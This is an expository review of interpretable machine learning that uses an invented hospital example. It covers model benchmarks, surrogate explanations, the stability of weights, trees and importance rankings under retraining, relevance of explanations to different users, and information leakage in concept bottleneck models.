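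### A benchmark of interpretable models

Even among interpretable models, the choice of model affects accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 real-world datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79. They tuned the methods on one part of each dataset and tested them on another, limiting ordinary decision trees to six levels so that people could still read them.

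For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first in accuracy. It is a GAM that builds its curves from many small corrections and can add interactions between pairs of inputs. The next group contained symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, a GAM that fits its curves with neural networks, and a lasso with squares and products of the inputs. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and a method that predicts from the most similar past cases came last.

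For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped, so they could hardly be ranked. Billa and colleagues could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best on it.

Some comparisons within one family show that using fewer parts can reduce accuracy considerably on one problem without reducing it on another. The plain lasso used fewer weights than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. Adding squares and products made the lasso more accurate but gave it many more terms. Symbolic regression fell behind on larger datasets, probably because its selection rule penalised long formulas too strongly to capture finer patterns.

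A method that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the usual algorithm, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to run. Rudin likewise says that interpretable models can require more computation and expert work, which she considers worthwhile for high-stakes decisions.

The benchmark included no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by giving up a large neural network. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues' own results show that such comparisons depend on the choice of interpretable model, so a deep network that is more accurate than a linear model may not be more accurate than an EBM.

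### What a surrogate can show

When a black box does predict better, people may keep it and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to its predictions. Doboszewski and Elder restate Rudin's objection by calling a surrogate a how-possibly explanation. Such an explanation, like the oxygen rule, shows one way the black box might work, without showing that it does.

Like Rudin, Afroogh and colleagues hold that if a surrogate model imitated a black box perfectly, there would be no black box left to explain. They conclude that a surrogate is either unfaithful to the black box or its faithfulness is unknown.

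Their argument assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim can be true, useful and testable. One such claim is that the network that flags patients who breathe fast would not flag patient A at 29 breaths a minute. The hospital can test this by running the network again with 29 instead of 32. It can also test the oxygen rule by running the network on two patients who differ only in whether they receive oxygen. The rule implies different answers for them, but the network gives the same answer, so the rule is false as an account of what the network responds to.

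In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They require explanations of a network's inner workings to be causal and falsifiable. An incomplete explanation can meet this standard if it implies what will happen when someone changes a particular part of the network.

Tests that change only the inputs cannot show whether the computer uses the hospital's original risk score or the version rewritten with sums and differences, because the two always agree. This does not matter for Räz's purposes, since both are the same function, but someone who wants to repair the program has to look inside it. The surrogate objection is therefore strong against a surrogate that people have checked only for overall agreement with the model, and much weaker against a specific claim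 that has survived attempts to refute it.

Doboszewski and Elder question whether scientists always need such an account. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio observations from around the world into images of black holes, but its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. The researchers trust the bright ring because it appears across different reconstruction methods, but not the exact positions of bright spots on the ring, which vary with the method. Doboszewski and Elder argue that researchers could use an opaque machine-learning method alongside these if they checked its results with independent methods.

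They do not extend this argument to every use of a black box. An error about a distant black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone a court has sentenced or refused parole may have a right to know why. Independent checks can show that a risk score is usually right, but a defendant who wants to contest their score also needs to know how the court arrived at it.

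## Stability when the data or the training changes

People who have learned how a risk score works may have to start again when its developers retrain it. Developers retrain models because new records arrive and old patterns stop holding. Some training programs also use random numbers, so two runs on the same records can produce different models. A model's predictions, its structure and the explanations people give of it may not be equally stable under these changes.

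### Predictions, structure and explanations

Suppose the invented hospital retrains its linear risk score after a year and gets

risk = −10 + 0.25 × age + 1.1 × breathing rate + 10 × confusion

The old weights were 0.3 for age and 1 for breathing rate. Patient A's risk moves from 43 to 42.7 per cent, B's from 20 to 19.8 and C's from 44 to 42. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) measure the stability of predictions by dividing the size of each change by the old prediction and averaging the results. The average for these three patients is 2.1 per cent.

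A model's structure is the form that produces its predictions, such as the weights of a linear model or the splits of a tree. For models that add up separate effects, Côté and Côté compare what each input contributes before and after retraining:

structural change = √( Σⱼ average of (new fⱼ(xⱼ) − old fⱼ(xⱼ))² )

Here fⱼ is the contribution of input j minus its average contribution, and the average inside the sum is over all cases. For the three patients, age adds 0.72 to the sum and breathing rate adds 0.38, so the structural change is √1.10, or about 1.05 percentage points.

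The predictions of such a model can change only if some part of the model changes. But the parts can change while the predictions hold steady, because the changes may cancel out. For patient A, the lower weight on age takes away 3.5 points and the higher weight on breathing rate adds 3.2, a net loss of only 0.3.

An explanation can change too. Imagine that a post-hoc method lists the three most important inputs as age, breathing rate and confusion one year, and as age, breathing rate and blood oxygen the next. The Jaccard index divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one:

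J = |first list ∩ second list| / |first list ∪ second list| = 2/4 = 0.5

The same index can compare the inputs that the lasso selects from different samples. How good a score is depends on the number of inputs available. If the hospital records only four inputs, any two lists of three share at least two, so 0.5 is the worst possible score. With 100 inputs, a score of 0.5 would be far better than chance.

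Researchers often have only one dataset, so they create variations of it. In a bootstrap, they draw 10,000 records at random from the original 10,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They then train a model on each resampled dataset and average the index over pairs of models.

### Two inputs with nearly the same information

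The weights of a linear model can be very unstable when two inputs are closely correlated. Suppose a nurse counts each patient's breaths and a monitor counts them as well. The hospital rescales both counts to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is r. If ordinary regression uses only these two inputs, and the outcomes scatter around the true line with variance σ², then over n patients

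variance of w₁ = variance of w₂ = σ² / (n(1 − r²))

covariance of w₁ and w₂ = −rσ² / (n(1 − r²))

At r = 0.99, 1/(1 − r²) is about 50, so each weight has about 50 times the variance it would have if the inputs were uncorrelated. The covariance is negative because a sample that gives one count too much weight tends to give the other too little. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives

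variance of (w₁ + w₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 + r))

This does not grow with the correlation. It falls by about half as r goes from 0 to 0.99. With 10,000 patients and a σ of 40 percentage points, the standard errors are as follows:

| Estimate | r = 0 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.40 points | 2.84 points |
| Sum of the two weights | 0.57 points | 0.40 points |

The data can determine the sum of the two weights because nearly every patient with a high count from the nurse also has a high count from the monitor. Only patients whose two counts differ provide information about how to divide that sum between the counts, and at r = 0.99 the counts rarely differ by much.

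One year the hospital might get weights of 5 for the nurse's count and 1 for the monitor's, and the next year 1 and 5. Changes of this size are typical for two independent samples with these standard errors. Both models add six points of risk for a patient whose counts are both one standard deviation above average. For other patients, the predictions differ by four times the gap between the two counts. That gap is typically about 0.14 standard deviations, so most predictions differ by roughly half a point. Yet someone reading the weights would conclude that the nurse's count mattered most in the first year and the monitor's in the second.

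The predictions are stable only for patients like those in the records. If the monitor fails and reports an average rate for a patient whose true rate is two standard deviations higher, the first model adds ten points and the second adds two.

### Yu's stability principle

In *Stability* (2013), the statistician Bin Yu proposed a general requirement that conclusions hold up under appropriate changes to the data or the model. She defines stability relative to an aim and a particular kind of change, so a model can be stable for prediction but unstable for explanation.

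To study how the brain processes what people see, Yu and her collaborators recorded brain activity while people watched films, and used the lasso to predict the activity of each small region from about 26,000 features of the film. The models predicted well, but the selected features were not reliable enough to support claims about the brain. Yu points out that the features that seem to drive a brain region should not depend on a practical decision such as whether a person spends two hours in the scanner or ten minutes less. When the researchers also considered the stability of the estimates when setting the lasso's penalty, the models used 60 per cent fewer features and lost only 1.3 per cent of their predictive performance.

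Murdoch, Yu and colleagues extend their warning about unstable lasso weights into a general rule that people should not interpret any part of a model that is unstable under appropriate changes. The rule does not require discarding the whole model. In the breathing example, the hospital should not interpret the separate weights, but it can interpret their sum.

The rule depends on which changes count as appropriate. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, say this choice must be justified by knowledge of the field and of how the data arose. A bootstrap that draws individual records suits data from roughly independent patients, but it would be misleading if many records came from repeated stays by the same few people. Yu and Kumbier also extend the principle to decisions made before training, such as how to clean the data or turn a medical question into a prediction task. If two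 defensible ways of filling in missing ages make different inputs appear important, a bootstrap of one cleaned dataset will not reveal the difference.

Strict stability checks will sometimes lead people to reject true findings, since a real but weak effect may disappear in a smaller sample. Yu accepts this because she thinks scientists already claim too much.

### Why a small change can alter a whole tree

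The usual tree algorithm chooses the first split with the smallest error, and the best candidates may be almost tied. Suppose that splitting the invented hospital's 10,000 patients on breathing rate leaves a total squared error of 1,700, and splitting them on age leaves 1,701. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, a single patient can add up to 1 to either total, so replacing a handful of patients could make the algorithm split on age first.

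Everything below the first split then changes as well, because the algorithm searches for later splits within different groups of patients. The original tree split on breathing rate first and then on age. The new one might be

```
Age 65 or more?
├── yes → Breathing rate 30 or more?
│         ├── yes → 48%
│         └── no  → 30%
└── no  → 19%
```

Patient A's risk rises only from 45 to 48 per cent. But the risk for a 40-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute drops from 45 to 19 per cent, because the new tree doesn't use breathing rate for younger patients. With one more split each, the two trees would still look different, but they would divide patients into the same four groups and compute the same function.

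Such near-ties are common. In an experiment on American credit data, *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) found 5,497 trees with nearly the lowest possible loss. These trees produced only 347 distinct sets of predictions, an average of about 16 trees per set.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) measures the distance between two decision trees. It treats each tree as a collection of paths, each with a range for every input and a predicted class. The distance between two paths grows as their ranges differ, and grows further if they predict different classes. The distance between two trees is the smallest total distance that can be achieved by matching their paths, including a penalty for any path left unmatched. The order of the splits along a path does not matter, so the two four-group trees would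 have a distance of zero.

They tested this on records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. A decision tree trained in the standard way on half the training data had four levels and used five inputs. Retrained on all the training data, it had two levels and used two inputs. The distance between the two trees was 11.21 per cent of the largest distance they consider possible. This is a big change, since moving the thresholds by an average of half their range produces a distance of only about 12.5 per cent.

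### Choosing a more stable model

Bertsimas and Digalakis also propose a way to select stable trees. They train many trees on resampled versions of an early batch of data, and many others on resampled versions of the full data. For each later tree, they calculate its average distance from the early trees and its accuracy on held-out patients. They discard any later tree that another matches or beats on both measures, and let the user choose among the rest. On the sarcoma data, the tree selected this way used the same inputs as before retraining, with one threshold slightly changed, for a distance of 0.18 per cent.

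Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable remaining tree instead of the most accurate tree in the collection reduced the average distance by 38 per cent but lowered the area under the curve from 0.80 to 0.763. In three of the six datasets, the most stable tree was more accurate on average than one selected by ordinary cross-validation.

The most stable trees also had 22 per cent fewer nodes, so parsimony and stability went together here. They can conflict in other models. Bertsimas and Digalakis cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that sparser regression models are less stable. The lasso, for example, can be unstable because it may keep only one of two nearly identical inputs, and a new sample can change which one it keeps.

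Another approach is to keep the new model close to the old one during retraining. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) penalises departures from the old tree by an amount that depends on how uncertain the model is about each case. Côté and Côté tested a simpler method, in which retraining starts from the old model's predictions and learns only corrections to them. For each of three car insurance datasets, they predicted how often customers claim, how much a claim costs, and the total cost. For the explainable boosting machine, the accurate type of GAM from the earlier benchmark, the method at least halved the structural change in eight of the nine tests. Predictions became at least 30 per cent more stable, and accuracy usually changed by less than 1 per cent.

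Without such measures, the simplest model was usually the most stable. On a Belgian dataset with 163,212 policyholders, the insurers' traditional linear method had the most stable structure and predictions but the worst average rank for accuracy. A smooth-curve GAM had the least stable structure, mainly because the data included few very old cars and its curve for car age shifted in that range.

Stability alone is a poor goal. A rule that gives every patient a risk of 28 per cent hardly changes from year to year, but it doesn't distinguish between patients. Starting from the old predictions also has a risk. If a new treatment really changes who needs intensive care, a model tied to last year's predictions may be slow to reflect it. The insurance tests could miss this problem because they simulated updates by dividing existing data.

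### Rankings of important inputs

People often explain a model by ranking its inputs by importance. To test how stable these rankings are, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, split each dataset at random 100 times, trained the models on each training portion, and compared the top inputs. The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings. Importance scores from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, were sometimes more consistent than the rankings from simpler models.

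Better ranking methods cannot fully solve this problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can always be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs. Suppose two models are equally good, but one relies more on the nurse's count and the other on the monitor's. A faithful ranking must put the nurse's count first for one model and the monitor's first for the other, so it cannot be stable, which would require the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable here only if it leaves the pair unranked.

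When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining the model can reverse their importance ranking half the time. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They propose averaging the importance scores over many models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. With 25 models or more, fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons flipped. But the average describes the models as a group. If the hospital uses only one of them, and that model relies almost entirely on the monitor, reporting a tie would mislead the staff about what happens when the monitor fails.

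For people who want to learn about the world, a summary over many models is better. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) look at all the good models for a dataset, called the Rashomon set, and repeat this for many bootstrap samples. Both steps matter because the set itself is unstable. Across 500 resamples of one artificial dataset with 124 cases, it contained from ten to more than ten thousand models. In one resample, some good models did not need a certain input, while in another every good model relied on it.

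For each resample of the data, their method calculates an input's importance in every good model, and it then averages the resulting distributions. They tested it on 50 fresh datasets from each of several known formulas and compared the ranges of importance it gave for different datasets. On the noisy data, the median overlap between ranges was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that used the Rashomon set without resampling.

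Finding every good model may not be necessary. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings based on the best 10,000 trees with rankings based on fewer, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The ranking from the single best tree reached a τ of 0.7 on only five datasets, while the ranking from the best 100 trees did so on 17.

Donnelly and colleagues also applied their method to cells infected with HIV, to find genes that predict how active the virus is. The top gene was LINC00486, which no earlier work had linked to HIV. On average, 78 per cent of the good trees relied on it. This is a useful lead for laboratory work, but all the cells came from two donors. Resampling shows that the result does not depend on a few particular cells, but it cannot show whether the result would hold in other people.

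### Does stability belong to interpretability?

Räz grants that linear models can depend heavily on the choice of inputs and that trees can be sensitive to small changes in the data. But he sets stability aside, as he does accuracy, because it concerns what people can learn about the world with a model. Training on another sample could have produced a different function, but that doesn't change the function they already have.

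He is right about a model that nobody will retrain. A doctor who can trace every path through the hospital's two-split tree understands that tree, even if changing ten patients in the training data would have produced a different one. The instability doesn't make the tree harder to follow, though it is a reason not to conclude that breathing rate matters more than age in pneumonia.

His argument does not cover explanations that vary while the model stays fixed. LIME, for example, fits its small linear model to randomly generated cases similar to the patient's. If two runs give different main reasons for the same prediction by the same network, at least one of them describes the network poorly. This lack of descriptive accuracy makes it harder to understand the model itself.

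Retraining is a harder case because hospital staff need a working understanding of the tool they use every day, and they lose it if the tree changes completely each year. This is true even if, as Räz could say, the hospital has a new function each year that its staff must learn. Bertsimas and Digalakis expect doctors to trust an updated tree more readily when it resembles the old one, though they did not test this. Stability therefore affects how long people can keep using the understanding of a model that simulatability helps them gain.

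### When instability is informative

Unstable weights can show that the data fit more than one explanation. If the weight shifts between the nurse's count and the monitor's while the predictions stay the same, the two counts are nearly interchangeable for prediction. The hospital could then save the nurses some work by dropping their count, provided it has a plan for when the monitor fails. Forcing a stable choice, for instance by always keeping the input listed first, would hide that the counts are nearly interchangeable.

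Instability can also come from a lack of data, as with the very old cars. The predictions help to tell the two causes apart. When inputs are interchangeable, their weights move in opposite directions and the predictions for ordinary cases hardly change. When there are too few cases of some kind, the predictions for those cases change too, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

When two inputs predict an outcome equally well, more records of the same kind may not show which one affects it. Suppose nearly all of a hospital's older patients have smoked for longer than its younger ones. Models based on age and models based on years of smoking might predict illness equally well, but they suggest different ways to prevent it. To tell the effects of age and smoking apart, researchers would need data on people who differ in one but not the other, such as older people who never smoked.

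A stable result can still be misleading. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would probably have appeared in almost every resample, because asthmatic patients throughout the records had received extra care.

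## Relevance to the user and fit with the field's vocabulary

An explanation of a model can be short, accurate and stable but still useless to its reader. For example, a table of weights helps a statistician check a hospital's risk score but does little for a patient who wants to know whether it is safe to go home.

### Different accounts for different people

Murdoch and colleagues define an interpretation as relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. They give an example from genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Suppose a model uses the activity of 20,000 genes to predict whether a tumour will respond to a drug. The patient might ask how often the drug works for similar people, and the doctor might ask which of this patient's genes lowered the prediction. The biologist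 might look for genes that act together, and the statistician might check whether the same genes turn up in every sample.

Murdoch and colleagues add that the four interpretations should be consistent. The doctor's account may omit most of the genes, but if it includes one that the model doesn't use, it is false for every audience.

Their definition covers both whether people understand an account and whether it answers their question, and an account can do one without the other. A patient can easily understand that each extra breath per minute adds one point to the risk and still not know whether to go home. A chart of error rates for similar patients might answer that question, but many patients could not read it. Better wording would make the chart understandable, but it would not make the statement about breathing answer the patient's question.

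The relevance of an account of a model also depends on what the user plans to do with the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients who receive the usual care, and under that care asthmatic patients did die less often. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

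### Testing with experts, with volunteers and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of testing. In the most demanding, which they call application-grounded, people do the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation while researchers count how many errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it important to compare the result with how well human-written explanations help people do the same task.

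Human-grounded tests use a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so lay people can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally grounded tests involve no people. Researchers score models on a formal proxy, such as the depth of a tree. This makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the proxy works.

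Most of the experiments on simulatability were human-grounded, and some deliberately excluded relevance by using meaningless input names or imaginary aliens. Excluding relevance is a sensible way to measure the effort of following a model, but it cannot show whether a doctor benefits from recognising an input.

Because tests with practitioners are expensive, Doshi-Velez and Kim would like to predict their results. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Patterns in the table could show which tasks have similar requirements. They suspect that the user's expertise and the time available matter a great deal, since someone at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. But each cell takes a real experiment to fill, so the table is a research plan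 that can't yet be used to choose methods.

### When opacity gets in the way

Some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the problem well enough to trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention software that sorts post or helps aircraft avoid collisions.

Grote applies similar reasoning to medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and few could explain how an ultrasound scanner produces its image, so he objects to opacity only where it threatens a purpose. The two main purposes he considers, use in new settings and good joint decisions, require different information.

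A model may fail in a new setting because it has learned a cue that exists only in its training data. Grote cites work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on networks that diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks were accurate, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. An engineer who checks such a network before another hospital adopts it needs to know which parts of the images it generally uses. Grote adds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving this problem, because larger and more varied training data might also solve it. Such data are hard to get in medicine.

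A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model's prediction for one patient needs an explanation of that prediction. The explanation must use terms the doctor can compare with medical knowledge and be short enough to read during a consultation.

Grote doubts that explanations of individual predictions are the best way to help patients, since interpreting charts and statistics burdens them too much. He would give them general information about how the model works, through a consent form or a conversation with the doctor. This fits the genomics example only if the patient wants general information. Some patients will want to know why the model gave *them* a high risk, and Grote does not show that they are wrong to ask.

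### Inputs that mean something

Doctors can compare a model with medical knowledge only if its inputs mean something to them. Suppose a company sells the invented hospital a score and, to protect its trade secrets, labels the 20 inputs x₁ to x₂₀. Even if the formula is short, accurate and easy to calculate, nobody at the hospital can judge whether a weight of −5 on x₁₇ is plausible, so the score fails Lipton's test of decomposability. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) lists both long calculations and unknown or poorly understood inputs as causes of opacity.

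Heavy processing can have the same effect as anonymous labels. A program might compress 300 laboratory results into ten latent variables, each a weighted mixture of all 300. Sankaran points out that people can interpret latent variables only if they can relate them to existing knowledge. Doctors can interpret BMI, which also combines measurements, because they already know it.

The history of the pneumonia model shows how much a meaningful input can matter. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program learned rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

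The researchers took the rule to the doctors on the project, as Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real, because most asthmatic patients with pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital.

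Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question this rule. The word "asthma" was enough to make the researchers suspicious, whereas the rule would have looked like any other if the input had been called x₁₇. They needed doctors to explain the pattern, because the doctors knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

The researchers then rejected the neural networks. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as training without asthmatic patients. But they worried because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

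Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a GAM that included terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, links that had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

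Users can also misunderstand a feature with a familiar name. One of the inputs was heart rate, but for 91 per cent of patients its value was zero, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. A doctor who took the values to be actual heart rates would have misread the model. Caruana and colleagues discovered the coding because the curve for heart rate had a strange shape.

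Meaningful inputs also make it easy to invent explanations. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the curve for age jumps at 67. They suggest this may be because people become less active or change their health insurance when they retire. They warn that the jump could equally come from overfitting or from a correlation with another input, and that the model does not show causes.

### Structure and scientific content

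In their review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. They use "explainability" for mapping that understanding onto domain knowledge, whereas many other authors use the word for post-hoc methods.

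Newton's law of gravitation has a simple structure with one constant. A reader can see from the formula that doubling the distance divides the force by four, whatever the value of the constant. Recognising the constant as the strength of gravity connects the formula to physics.

People can understand a model's structure without being able to make that connection. Cosmologists describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with short formulas. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot explain why it has that shape. The score with anonymous inputs is similar, except that the company has the missing knowledge and is hiding it.

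Gambhir and colleagues claim that the reverse never happens. They argue that to connect a model with domain knowledge, someone must first identify a part of the model or something it does, which already counts as some interpretation. They test the claim on hard cases. One is an extremely long calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force, full of nearly impossible integrals. Physicists can still work out how the result varies with the strength of the force, and they relate that pattern to the theory. Another is a surrogate, here a network trained to imitate a slow simulation. Its inner workings are opaque, but physicists can feed it noisier data or check it in situations where they know the right answer.

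The surrogate is a borderline case under their definition. The physicists have learned how its outputs vary but not how it computes them. If that is enough for interpretability, any model that people can run and observe is partly interpretable. The claim would then be almost trivial, because nobody can explain a behaviour without first noticing it.

The examples in the review suggest that connecting more of a model with physics doesn't require understanding more of its structure. Gambhir and colleagues describe lattice gauge theory, which simulates quantum fields on a grid, as highly explainable even though it is numerically very complex. They also say that surrogate models need a lot of explainability and only a little interpretability. In both cases, the model's physical meaning comes mainly from how people built it or what they built it to imitate.

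Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the models that are neither interpretable nor explainable. Yet they also say its design uses the biological fact that parts of a protein that lie close together have correlated histories of mutation. By their own definitions, this makes AlphaFold partly explainable. Elsewhere in the review they treat both properties as spectrums, which suits AlphaFold better than a grid with four boxes.

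Researchers can also start from domain knowledge and use a known concept to guide their search for structure. For example, to find out whether a network that analyses particle collisions represents the mass of a jet (a spray of particles), they can train a small second model to predict the mass from the network's internal numbers. But Gambhir and colleagues point out that accurate predictions of the mass would not show that the network *uses* it for its own predictions. To establish that, researchers still have to examine the network's internal structure, so the claim holds for explanations of how a network reaches its output.

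### Building named concepts into a network

Instead of searching a finished network for familiar concepts, developers can require it to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for knee X-rays. Their network first estimates ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone:

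ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of estimated concepts and ŷ is the prediction. Everything that affects the prediction must pass through ĉ, the bottleneck. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, but new images need no labels.

Developers can train the two stages separately or together. In joint training, the computer chooses f and g to minimise

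Σᵢ [ outcome loss(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ concept loss(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where cᵢⱼ is the label for concept j in image i. The constant λ sets how much errors in the concepts count. At λ = 0 nothing ties the middle layer to the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and meets the estimates of g only afterwards. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its estimates.

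Suppose the invented hospital builds such a model for chest X-rays with two concepts, fluid around the lungs and lung collapse, each scored from 0 to 1. The second stage is

risk = 10 + 25 × fluid + 20 × collapse

For one patient the network estimates 0.8 for fluid and 0.1 for collapse, so the risk is 10 + 20 + 2, or 32 per cent. A radiologist sees that the supposed fluid is only a shadow and sets that score to 0, which lowers the risk to 12 per cent. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention, and found that accuracy rose substantially when they simulated experts correcting some of the concepts. They stress that an intervention changes the model's estimate and does not show what would happen if a doctor drained the fluid.

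The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy for X-rays. On 36,369 images, the typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.418 for the jointly trained bottleneck model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also trained models to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network and about 24 per cent for the models trained in separate stages.

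The estimates of the birds' attributes were wrong only about 3 per cent of the time, but Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A network could therefore predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak, without using the wings.

### Hidden information in named concepts

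Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, summarises evidence that something like this happens. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency maps to models for the same X-rays and birds, and showed that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features.

Researchers call the problem leakage. A concept leaks if its score contains information that the true concept does not. Suppose the invented network gives 0.91 for fluid when the image comes from a portable scanner and 0.89 when it does not. A radiologist would read both scores as "fluid present". But portable scanners are used for patients too ill to leave their beds, and a flexible second stage could learn to predict a much higher risk at 0.91 than at 0.89.

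Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. There are two forms:

- task leakage, when I(estimated concept; outcome) > I(true concept; outcome)
- leakage between concepts, when I(estimated concept; another concept) > I(true concept; another concept)

The portable scanner is a case of task leakage, which also spoils interventions. When the radiologist corrects 0.91 to exactly 1, the hint about the scanner disappears, and the prediction may get worse even though the correction was right. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns of this effect and measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 88, the extra eight points are leakage. *Measuring Leakage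 in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that people cannot read a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more drastic test. The researchers gave each training image the concept labels of another image and retrained the models. The labels then carried no information about the picture, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts could only guess, with 10 per cent accuracy for ten classes. A "label-free" design did much better, because its second stage predicted the class from the exact values of the concept scores. The researchers' own design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

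Low leakage is not always good news. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both forms in four designs, with one training run for each:

| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

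The energy-based design has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores contain no hidden information, but they also do not explain the prediction. Anyone who uses a leakage score also has to check that changing the concepts changes the output.

An early remedy was to round every concept to yes or no before the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of limiting how much information gets through. Both 0.91 and 0.89 become 1, so the hint about the scanner is lost. But rounding cannot stop the network from estimating "black wings" by recognising a crow, since the answer is yes either way.

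Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody labelled scales, for example, a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles. Experiments on the bird data show that designs with little leakage degrade most when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore accepts "benign" leakage, which makes a model more accurate without spoiling interventions, and proposes training models to predict well even after someone has set all the concepts to their true values.

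This answers the worry about interventions well, but it is weaker on understanding. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if the second stage receives only rounded concepts, a reader can work out its prediction from them exactly, however short the list. The concepts fail to explain the disease or the species. With leakage, the list leaves out part of the reason for the prediction itself. A hospital might accept that in return for accuracy, but it should tell the radiologists that the named concepts only partly explain the predictions.

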